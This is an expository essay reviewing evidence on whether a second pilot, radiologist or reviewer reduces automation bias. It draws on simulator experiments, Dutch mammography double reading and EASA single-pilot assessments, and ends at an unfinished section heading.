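# Whether second crew members and double reading reduce automation bias

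## Automation bias and the ways of adding a second person

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits and have since found it in hospitals and missile crews. A common response is to add a person, such as a co-pilot, a second radiologist or another staff officer. This is called human redundancy, and it means giving the same checking task to two or more people so that one can catch what another misses. Redundancy may not reduce automation bias, however, because the two people often work from the same machine.

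### Two kinds of error

The standard definition of automation bias comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots on simulated flights in highly computerized cockpits. They describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. This short cut produces two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors when they follow the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it.

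By definition, automation bias occurs only when available information contradicts the automation. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when nothing in the cockpit conflicts with it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. A second person therefore looks like a promising remedy, because wherever the bias occurs, there was contradicting information that a more careful person could have found.

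Jovchevski and his co-authors give a simple cockpit example of an omission error. An aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not correct the drift, although the altimeter reading clearly does not match the flight plan. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a commission error in a simulator trial. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the engine-monitoring system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

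*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that found both errors. In it, 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient, and the system's drug reference held the information needed to spot it. The students were told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against the reference. They missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous one in 77.8% of scenarios (omission). They also withheld the safe one in 64.3% (commission), compared with 7.4% without alerts.

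### What the aid adds and what it costs

People also miss things when they work without automation, so demonstrating automation bias requires a comparison group that does the same work unaided. Skitka describes such a comparison in *Automation*, her final report on research funded by NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates each did eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and recommended what to do. The map and gauges were on the same screen, so participants could check the aid with little more than a glance.

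The eight flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to report six, and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka's team told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, and the unaided students missed 0.18. A miss meant the student pressed no button at all, since even a wrong press counted as noticing. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six is 59% accuracy, which matches the 41% miss rate printed in Aviation Today.) Aided students made more errors on the six wrong directives, following 3.92 on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

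Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67% of events right against 83.68% for the unaided group. The aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, but led to a little over two fewer on the unreported events and almost four fewer on the wrong directives, for a net gain of about five. Removing the aid would therefore lose eleven correct responses to recover six. A second person is meant to recover some of those six while keeping the eleven.

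Simple gullibility doesn't easily explain the result, because the students thought the aid less reliable than it was. They estimated that it reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), though with 39 students and answers given after the task, this can't establish a cause. The student and the aid can be seen as already a redundant pair, since both monitored the same gauges, and students in these pairs checked less than students who worked alone.

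Undergraduates with two five-minute practice runs differ greatly from airline crews, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to other settings. The direction of the effect seems more likely to hold. Jovchevski and his co-authors cite an earlier engine-fire simulation by Mosier and others that also had a comparison group. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, compared with 25% who made the same error using a traditional checklist.

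The evidence is thinner for language models such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticizing such models. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those offered error-free advice. No group worked without the model, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. Some researchers suspect that fluent, confident prose makes the bias worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that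 had tested it directly.

### Ways of adding a person

Arrangements for having a second person check the work vary widely, mostly in what that person has already seen when they decide.

One choice is when the second person checks. In parallel checking, two people check at the same time, like a pilot and co-pilot watching one instrument panel. Skitka used this arrangement in a further experiment that compared one-person with two-person crews, both with the aid. In sequential checking, one person checks after the other, as when a pharmacist reviews a prescription that a doctor has already signed. In medical imaging, having two readers examine the same image is called double reading. It can take either form, with the readers working separately or in turn.

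Ways of adding a second person also differ in whether that person knows the first one's answer. A blinded second reader cannot see the first reader's decision before making their own. A radiology department can arrange blinding by hiding the first report, but it is close to impossible on a flight deck, where the two pilots sit side by side and are supposed to talk. An unblinded reader can concentrate on whatever the first reader found doubtful, which may be efficient, but also starts with a reason to think the rest is fine.

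When two readers disagree about a case, arbitration sends it to a third reader or a group. A department without arbitration needs another rule, such as calling the patient back if either reader is suspicious. Arbitration can't correct an error that both readers missed, because only disagreements reach the arbitrator. The arbitrator can also side with the wrong reader, leaving an error uncorrected even though one reader caught it.

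The remaining choice is who sees the machine's output, and when. Both people may see it, only one may see it, or each may have to record a judgement first. This choice is separate from blinding the readers to each other. Two radiologists who do not know what the other reported are properly blinded, but they still share an influence if the same software has put the same marks on the mammogram for both. A second reader who never opens the software but can read the first reader's report may still pick up a software mistake that the first reader accepted. A second reader avoids both influences only by seeing neither the report nor the software's marks.

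Choosing a more senior second reader offers only limited protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures may not match those in any real clinic. Still, they suggest that a very experienced second reader who sees the same wrong suggestion as a junior colleague is more likely to get the case wrong than right.

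### A colleague's slip and a shared error

Adding a second person is intuitively appealing mainly because that person can catch slips. Suppose a pilot hears a clearance to 12,000 feet and dials in 21,000. The cause is specific to that pilot, and the co-pilot, who heard the same clearance, has no particular reason to make the same mistake. The co-pilot can also detect the error by comparing the number on the dial with the number the controller gave.

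When two pilots face the false fire warning, the captain reads it and reaches for the engine shutdown. The first officer sees that the captain's action matches the warning. This feels like confirmation, but the captain's opinion came from the warning, so the first officer has counted one source twice. To catch the error, the first officer has to check the other fire indicators when nothing seems out of order. Omission errors are even harder to catch because there is no claim to test. The second person has to search the whole panel for a problem that neither the aid nor the colleague has flagged.

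Getting the second person to look may not be enough either. Jovchevski and his co-authors separate weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. A partner who looks helps against the weak form, but one with the strong form may see the conflict and still defer to the machine. Lyell and his co-authors cite some experimental support for this worry from studies in which people made commission errors after they had looked at all the information needed to avoid them, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing".

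*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the US Army's Patriot missile system as its military example of commission errors. This seems to have been a case of the strong form. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot units fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and his co-authors, the operators complied with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

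These arrangements should be judged by their joint miss rate, the share of errors that every reviewer misses. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 41 errors in a hundred, the rate of Skitka's aided students on unreported events. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss does not make the other's more likely, about 17 errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, all 41 get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. We can't tell which case applies from the second reviewer's overall accuracy. Someone who catches 95% of errors when working alone still adds nothing if the other 5% are the ones that the first reviewer and the machine let through. Studies of a second pilot or radiologist therefore need to measure how far that person brings the joint miss rate below the miss rate of one person with the same aid, and under which arrangement.

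The same question now arises for staff products, the documents that a military staff prepares for a commander, such as intelligence summaries, estimates and proposed courses of action. When a language model writes the first draft, officers can make an omission error by missing a report that the draft leaves out, or a commission error by passing on a claim that the source reports contradict. Several officers may review the draft before it reaches the commander, but if they all start from it, they share an aid much as two pilots share one warning display.

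## The case that a second person is a real safeguard

European guidelines recommend that two readers examine each screening mammogram, and European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. Defenders of these standard practices argue that trained people make mistakes at different times and overlook different things, so a second person checking the same material will catch errors the first missed. They add that the second person costs little compared with the harm prevented, and that no machine can yet do the job as well.

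### Cancers the first reader missed

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counted what second readers found in 99,013 consecutive mammograms from the Dutch screening programme, taken in the south of the country between July 2013 and January 2015. Two blinded radiologists from a team of 13 judged each mammogram. The programme had no arbitration and recalled a woman for further tests if either reader found something suspicious. The researchers then collected hospital records for about two years to learn which women had cancer.

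The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women whom the first readers had cleared, and 82 of them had cancer. Adding the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Both radiologists missed another 168 cancers. Of these, 162 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and the programme found the other six by reviewing cases flagged by the staff who took the images. The 168 misses give a rough joint miss rate of 19% (168 of 866 cancers), compared with 29% (250 of 866) for the first readers alone. The second readers caught about a third of the cancers that the first readers missed.

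That is a substantial gain, but much less than independent readers would achieve. If the second readers were as good as the first and their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 72 cancers. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because some interval cancers develop after the screening. The other missed cancers were presumably visible but hard for anyone to spot.

### What the extra cancers cost

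Of the 612 extra recalls, 530 were false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer found. The first readers' recalls produced fewer than four false alarms per cancer found. Of the 530 women, 422 needed only further imaging, and the other 108 had a biopsy that found no cancer.

The programme also paid for about 1,200 extra readings per extra cancer detected. Coolen and her co-authors put the total cost of a screening examination at €66 in 2014, of which less than a tenth went to the radiologists. If both readings cost the same, the second one cost at most about €4,000 per extra cancer, not counting the cost of following up false alarms.

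The number of false alarms depends very much on how readily readers recall women. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2006, when single readers recalled only 1.24% of women. The second readers could see the first reader's decision but tried not to look before making their own, and the two readers discussed any disagreement. Double reading raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 63.9% to 68.6%, with fewer than three extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The detection rate rose only from 4.64 to 4.98 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

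It also mattered who the second reader was. Two of the eight radiologists in the earlier series were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. Duijm and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing the second radiologist with two radiographers, the staff who take the images. Recalling every woman whom the radiologist or the radiographers flagged would have raised sensitivity to 75.2%, but with a recall rate of 1.96% instead of 1.36%. On these numbers, a department short of radiologists could still get much of the benefit of double reading if it accepted more false alarms.

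Arbitration may even eliminate the extra recalls from double reading. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, cite an analysis of England's national screening programme that compared double reading plus arbitration with hypothetical single reading. The combination found more cancers and recalled fewer women, presumably because the arbitrators dismissed many recalls that only one reader wanted.

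Coolen and her co-authors cite less favourable results from studies by Posso and others, in which double reading with arbitration found about as many cancers as single reading. Posso's team concluded that it was not cost-effective. Coolen's team think that differences in programme design and their own larger sample may explain the disagreement. They also acknowledge that their first readers knew a colleague would look at the same images. If those readers would have been more careful alone, the comparison overstates what the second reader adds.

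### Whether the extra cancers matter

A more serious objection is that many of the extra cancers the second reader finds may be harmless, in which case a higher detection rate could do more harm than good. In the English analysis, cancers that only the second reader detected were smaller, had spread to fewer lymph nodes and were of lower grade, meaning that their cells looked less abnormal. Some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the woman. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they did not need.

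The Dutch results only partly support this objection. Among invasive cancers, 59.0% of those found only by the second reader were of the lowest grade, compared with 39.8% of those found by the first reader. The cancers found only by the second reader also tended to be smaller and to have spread to the lymph nodes less often, but with only 82 cancers these differences were not statistically significant. Surgical treatment did not differ significantly either, so any woman whose cancer was harmless probably had much the same surgery as the others.

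Defenders of double reading can reply that screening exists to find cancers early, when they are small, and that some of the extra cancers were plainly serious. Even on the extreme assumption that every extra cancer still confined to the milk ducts and every invasive one of the lowest grade was harmless, that leaves 25 invasive cancers of intermediate or high grade that the first reader had missed. On that assumption, though, the number of false alarms per useful detection rises from 6.5 to about 21.

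The benefit to patients therefore remains uncertain, and Coolen and colleagues could not test whether double reading reduced the number of interval cancers. But the objection is about the value of finding certain cancers, and it doesn't undermine the claim that second readers catch what first readers miss. Even a harmless cancer was on the image that the first reader cleared.

### What a second pilot is for

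Airlines can't provide a similar count because they have no single-pilot flights to compare with. According to *Enhanced ground support*, a paper on simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center, the main reason crews have stayed at two while automation has improved is that each pilot makes up for the other's failures, including mistakes and incapacitation.

When there are two pilots, each cross-checks the other's actions and decisions. They also share the workload. Normally one flies while the other monitors and helps with navigation and radio calls, but a pilot alone has to do everything. The second pilot can also take over if the first falls ill, falls asleep or dies.

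EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned the most thorough recent assessment of what would be lost without the second pilot. Aircraft manufacturers had approached the agency with two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, which might come later, one pilot would fly the whole way. The researchers examined whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

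Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the risk of extended minimum-crew operations using literature reviews, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. They then examined how a list of events, such as an engine failure or a fuel leak, would differ if one pilot were asleep. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

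Cross-checking was one of their main concerns. They expect that aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can question any decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check their own work and may well overlook their own errors.

They found no adequate substitute for a colleague's watchfulness either. In a 1971 simulator study they cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A co-pilot can see closing eyes, sweating or illogical inputs, and can ask a question to check. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate can't yet match this, and regular visits from cabin crew would leave long gaps. Fatigue makes the problem worse. In one of the project's experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen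 asleep.

EASA accepted the conclusion and said that new cockpit technology would first have to be proven in two-pilot flight. But the finding is limited as evidence about error catching. EASA listed five main concerns: incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, toilet breaks and cross-checking. Only cross-checking is directly about catching a colleague's errors, so the case for two pilots would remain strong even if they were poor at it. The manufacturers also bore the burden of proof, and they had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The finding was that equal safety had not been demonstrated, which is weaker than showing that one pilot is less safe.

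### Nine crews in a simulator

The more direct evidence on cross-checking comes from one of the project's simulator experiments. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each, one pilot left the cockpit during the cruise and the other flew alone until something went wrong. The absent pilot returned within a few minutes of being called, but was supposed to only observe for 15 minutes, to imitate the effects of waking from sleep.

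On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger became seriously ill while Lisbon, the most likely place to land, closed because of strong crosswinds. One pilot flying alone had received the closure notice but overlooked it and set course for Lisbon. He realized his mistake while explaining the situation to the returning captain, and the crew went to Faro instead. The captain helped without spotting the error himself, because explaining the decision made the pilot look at it again.

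According to the study's summary, pilots chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty in eight of the 18 runs, and crews later changed the choice in four of those. The separate accounts of the two scenarios describe only two changes, so the count is uncertain. The study can show that a returning colleague sometimes helps to correct a decision, but not how often two pilots would have avoided the error, because no crew had both pilots present throughout.

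Having two pilots back in the cockpit did not guarantee a good decision either. In the other scenario, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, two hydraulic systems failed and the aircraft displayed a warning to land as soon as possible. Three crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after touchdown and were still working. By that calculation, every nearby runway was too short, so the crews were left with London, about an hour further away. The researchers could not tell whether the crews deliberately left out the reversers to allow a larger safety margin or forgot them, in which case the second pilot did not catch the mistake.

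Aircraft alerts sometimes helped pilots notice their errors. One pilot, flying alone and under pressure, accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed when the aircraft gave another alert, and he switched the autopilot back on.

### Relieving the workload

Sharing work is a separate benefit from catching errors, and evidence for the first should not count as evidence for the second. In the A350 study, the pilots who had flown alone rated their mental workload on a scale from zero to ten. For the hydraulic failures, their median rating fell from 7.9 when they were alone to 6.8 once both pilots were back on duty. For the sick passenger, it rose from 3.0 to 4.0.

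These ratings don't isolate the effect of a second pilot. The work changed as each scenario developed, and six of the nine returning pilots in the hydraulic scenario began helping before the 15 minutes were up. Ratings also varied widely between pilots. During the hydraulic failures, two pilots rated their solo workload at the maximum of ten, and two rated it zero. Many pilots credited the A350's automation and thought an older aircraft would have been much harder to manage alone.

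NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration made a more direct comparison in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aim was to "quantify the human pilot contribution to current-day flight operations". Accident records are a poor guide to that contribution because there is little quantitative data on the accidents that crews prevent. The researchers compared normal two-pilot crews with reduced crews and single pilots. They used different crews for each arrangement so that practice in one could not affect results in another. The simulated problems included a hydraulic leak, a drive shaft failure and the loss of both generators.

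Workload could reach critical levels when a single pilot had to deal with such problems. This is good evidence for keeping a second pilot, or at least for not removing one from today's cockpits. It may also bear indirectly on automation bias, because a pilot with less to do has more time to look at other instruments, but workload ratings don't measure whether pilots use the time that way.

The other EASA simulator experiment gave less support to the view that a solo stretch harms performance. In an Airbus A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire about as well after one pilot had been resting as they did in normal flight. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment mainly tested how quickly two pilots could work as a crew again, which participants said they found difficult.

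### When the instruments are wrong

In most of these examples, one person corrected another's oversight or mistake. Coolen's radiologists examined the images themselves, and her team describes no detection software that could have misled them both. The pilot who set course for Lisbon had overlooked a correct notice. In the hydraulic scenario, the aircraft automatically detected the failures and displayed a clear diagnosis. A colleague who trusted the available information could therefore help.

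These cases don't show whether a second pilot would resist a false warning that had already misled the first. Rutten and colleagues note in their final report that malfunctions are hardest to detect, for one pilot or two, when the aircraft gives no alert and the wrong data looks plausible. Their example is GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals and the aircraft displays the wrong position.

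## The case that a second person using the same aid changes little

Two experiments from around 2000 tested whether a second person helps when an automated aid is wrong. In one, students monitored a simulated flight alone or in pairs, and in the other, professional pilots flew a simulator in crews of two. Having a partner did not stop people from missing problems that the aid failed to report, or from following its wrong advice. But only the student experiment compared pairs with people working alone, and it gave the second student a lot of other work to do.

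### Students in pairs and alone

Before these experiments, nearly all research on automation bias had studied people working alone. Skitka saw reasons to expect a second person to help. Two people watching the same gauges should have more chances to notice a problem, and people often perform better just because someone else is present. In a 1920 experiment she cites, 93% of participants came up with more word associations with others present than alone.

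She also saw reasons for doubt, since the presence of others can distract people, especially from complex or unfamiliar tasks, and they may put less effort into a shared task (social loafing).

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, directly compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs of students. They did the same simulated flying task as the students in her earlier comparison of aided and unaided monitoring, but this time everyone had the monitoring aid. Everyone got the same warnings about the aid as in the earlier experiment. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives, so each pair and each solo student had six chances to make each kind of error.

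In each pair, the researchers picked one student at random to be the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The other student, the co-pilot, helped watch for events. Co-pilots also received 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Crew size had no significant effect on either. About half of the participants made no omission errors, but almost 80% made at least two commission errors.

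Of the other measures the researchers tried, which included adding the word "Verify" to the aid's directives, only explicit training about automation bias lowered commission errors, to an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the usual training. (A 1998 conference abstract says that training reduced omission errors, but Skitka's NASA report and the 2000 paper both say commission errors.)

### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

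This result doesn't show that pairs and solo students did equally well. With only 48 of each, a real but modest benefit could easily have been too small to distinguish from chance. Skitka's NASA report also gives one average for everybody instead of one for each group, so it isn't clear which group did better.

The standard deviation for omission errors was 1.81, so the averages for pairs and solo students had to differ by roughly 0.7 errors out of six to reach statistical significance.

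Suppose co-pilots watched as closely as pilots, told them everything they saw, and missed events independently of them. Solo students would then have missed about 2.6 of the six unreported events and pairs about 1.1, which average to the reported 1.85. The experiment would almost certainly have detected such a large difference, so the pairs probably fell well short of what two independent monitors would achieve.

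A smaller benefit is harder to rule out. In the Dutch screening programme, the second radiologist caught about a third of the cancers that the first missed. If the co-pilots had helped as much, solo students would have missed about 2.2 events and pairs about 1.5. The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The evidence on commission errors is stronger. These errors were more common, so reducing them by a third would have produced a larger gap, with about 3.9 errors for solo students and 2.6 for pairs. An experiment of this size would detect that gap about nine times in ten, but it could easily miss a reduction of a fifth.

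In Skitka's earlier comparison of aided and unaided students, those who worked alone with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. In the crew experiment, participants with the usual training followed 3.84, even though half of the crews in that group were pairs. If having a partner had cut these errors by a third, the average should have been closer to 3.3.

Omission errors fell between the two experiments, from 2.44 among the aided students to 1.85. Partners may have contributed, but comparing the experiments can't settle this because other things changed too. In the second experiment, the session was half as long and the aid failed an average of three times per flight instead of one and a half, which gave everyone more reason to distrust it.

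### A co-pilot with other work to do

The multiplication problems are a more serious difficulty. If the flights were as long as in the earlier experiment, the 75 problems averaged one every 27 seconds. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so a co-pilot busy multiplying 47 by 68 could miss the whole event.

Solo students had no multiplication to do, so the experiment compared one person with two people who had more total work. It provides little evidence about the effect of adding a second person whose only job is to check.

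The co-pilot also could not act alone. A co-pilot who noticed an event the aid had not reported had to tell the pilot in time for the pilot to press the button. If the aid gave a wrong directive, the co-pilot had to speak before the pilot obeyed it. When the co-pilot spoke too late or the pilot took no notice, the error was scored the same as if neither student had noticed anything. Some of the pairs' errors may therefore have been failures to communicate, in which case both students missed a problem less often than the scores suggest.

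In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey criticize the experiment because the researchers did not measure who checked what. Without such measurements, it is difficult to tell whether students made less effort when they had a partner. The co-pilots may have hardly looked at the gauges while the pilots worked as hard as they would have alone, or the co-pilots may have looked often while the pilots relaxed because someone else was watching. Giving the co-pilot less arithmetic would probably help in the first case, but in the second it might only encourage the pilots to relax further.

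Skitka's team could reply that real co-pilots are busy too. They set the problems to keep the co-pilot occupied, because an experiment with an idle one would have exaggerated what a second pilot adds on a working flight. Radio calls and route changes continue when a gauge goes wrong, and an emergency usually brings more of them.

This is a fair reply, but multiplication is a poor substitute for a co-pilot's work in one respect, because it keeps the co-pilot's eyes off the instruments and provides no information about the flight. A pilot entering a new route has to look at the map and may notice a waypoint that the aid failed to announce. A pilot talking to a controller may hear something that conflicts with the display. The reply is also weaker outside the cockpit, where a second radiologist reading a mammogram, or an officer assigned to review a draft, may have no competing task.

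### Professional crews without a solo comparison

Professional crews should avoid some of these problems because they have real duties and experience of working together. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) tested whether professional crews would make errors as often as single pilots and student teams had. The crews flew the mini-ACFS, a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, and faced events that included a false engine-fire warning. The researchers again tested training about automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify the automation's reports.

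Automation bias persisted in these crews. Neither the training nor the prompts had any effect on the professionals, although one of the two had helped the students. The best predictors of pilots' performance on the experimental legs were their performance on a control leg and the importance of the event.

The link with the control leg suggests that differences in pilots' ordinary habits mattered more than anything the researchers added. If so, an airline might gain more from a second pilot who monitors well than from one who is merely present, though the experiment did not test this. The link with importance presumably means that pilots caught more of the most important events. That would make the errors less dangerous than a simple count suggests, but the false fire warning shows that pilots can still make errors when the event is important. An engine fire is among the most important events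 a crew can face, and a convincing false warning of one puts pressure on them to act quickly.

The main weakness of the NASA simulation is that it tested only two-person crews, with no solo control group. Skitka explains that the main purpose of her student experiment was to provide the missing comparison. The claim that professional crews err about as often as solo pilots therefore rests on two indirect comparisons. One is with the student pairs, who did no better than students working alone. The other is with the solo pilots in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and others.

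Comparing crews in one study with solo pilots in another is risky, because any difference between the studies can hide the effect of a colleague or look like one. The crews may have been more or less experienced than the solo pilots, or may have faced events that were easier or harder to notice. The researchers also gave the two groups different instructions. They tested training and prompts on the crews, and tested whether making the solo pilots accountable for their performance would reduce errors. If the crews had the harder task, a second pilot could have helped considerably even though crews and solo pilots made about as many errors.

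The study of professional pilots shows that having two trained pilots does not eliminate automation bias, but it does not show that the second pilot makes no difference. Among the Dutch radiologists, the second reader was useful even though the two readers together still missed many cancers.

The solo study gives one reason to doubt that a colleague's presence makes a pilot more careful. The researchers' instructions making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the instructions, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. A colleague is also an outside source of accountability, and may work no better than the instructions did. But the researchers found the link with felt accountability only in a later analysis, and pilots who were already careful may have been more inclined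 to say they felt accountable.

The older simulation in which 75% of those with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine may offer some further evidence. Aviation Today calls the users of the automated version "crews". If each crew had two pilots, having a second pilot did not prevent the error in three out of four crews. Again, though, the researchers compared two kinds of checklist rather than solo pilots with pairs, so a solo pilot might have done even worse.

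The student and professional experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The student experiment had a proper comparison group but an artificial second role, while the professional experiment had realistic roles but no comparison group. Someone who believes that a second pilot catches many automation errors must suppose that the multiplication hid the benefit in the first experiment and that differences between studies hid it in the second. Both could be true, but that is less likely than either alone. However, much the same research group ran both experiments, so they are weaker evidence than matching results from separate teams would be. Together, they give good reason to doubt that a second pilot with the same display halves these errors, but much weaker reason to think that the benefit is zero.

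### Remembering warnings that never appeared

In the simulator trial described earlier, solo pilots who explained their decisions after the false engine fire often "remembered" other signs of fire that had not been present. These false memories may make the error harder for a colleague to correct. Judging by their questionnaires, the pilots in the trial knew the right procedure and ignored it, but some of the solo pilots may have sincerely believed that they had followed it.

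Mosier calls this phantom memory, and her team found that it persisted in crews. Pilots learn that a real fire normally produces several indications at once, so two pilots who have both accepted that there is a fire may fill in the same missing details. Comparing what they saw gives them reason to question a temperature warning that only one of them remembers, but it may not help if both remember it.

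Such false memories would make automation bias harder to detect afterward. An investigator who interviews two pilots separately will usually treat matching accounts as strong evidence. If both pilots misremember, the investigator could conclude that several instruments had failed, when only one message was wrong and neither pilot had checked it against the other instruments. The pilots would also learn little, since they would have no reason to think they had skipped a check. Flight recordings would be a better guide than the pilots' memories, even when those memories agree.

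Phantom memory also limits how much a crew gains by talking before it acts. If a first officer asks whether the captain has confirmed the fire, a captain who falsely remembers doing so will confidently say yes. The first officer would do better to read the other indicators directly. However, the research does not show how soon these memories form, so they may be a greater problem in interviews after a flight than during one.

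### Failing to look or choosing the computer

How much a second person could help depends partly on the form of automation bias. A colleague can counter the weak form by reading out the gauges. In the strong form, people see that the gauges conflict with the computer and still trust the computer. Aviation Today suggests this happens partly because people treat the computer as an authority and assume it is smarter than they are. If both crew members think this way, they may both dismiss the same correct gauge.

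Skitka used a written scenario to investigate which form causes commission errors. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft when they hear a loud bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with different information each time about how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

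The students showed no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most of them followed it, whether or not it was the computer. When both were equally reliable, they chose each about equally often. The distance to the airport made no significant difference, even though shutting down the wrong engine would be much more dangerous far from a runway.

Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in her flight task mainly because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they saw the readings and rejected them. This suggests that a second person could help, since many people would change their minds if a colleague pointed out that the gauges contradicted the aid.

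But the decision was much easier in the scenario than it would be in flight. The students had the contradicting information in front of them, had been told exactly how far to trust each source, and had nothing else to do. A real pilot has to find the contradiction, often while busy, and rarely knows that a gauge is right 80% of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out that pilots under pressure see a conflict and still trust the computer, as the Patriot operators seem to have done in 2003.

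The engine scenario also left open whether people prefer acting to doing nothing, because both sources indicated shutting down an engine and the students had no option of waiting. Such a preference may have caused some of the commission errors in the flight task, where the aid's wrong directives always called for action, while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing or something else. If it did, a co-pilot who shares the preference will be slow to tell the pilot to stop.

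Students also differed in ways the overall average didn't show. Most commonly, they followed either the computer or the gauges in about 12 of the 18 choices. Students who followed the computer more often tended to score higher on a measure of closed-mindedness, but the correlation was weak (0.26) and may be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among many personality measures.

If these leanings are stable, a pair's chance of catching a wrong directive may depend on who is in it. Two people who both favour the computer would rarely challenge it, while a mixed pair would at least have a disagreement to discuss. Skitka assigned the pilot and co-pilot roles at random and did not match partners by how much they trusted automation, so her crew experiment can't show whether mixed pairs do better.

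Her scenario suggests that a second person will be most useful when they point out the contradicting reading to their partner. Having that reading in view is not enough, since participants in the crew experiment followed more than half of the aid's wrong directives even though the gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid.

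## The case that independence matters more than headcount

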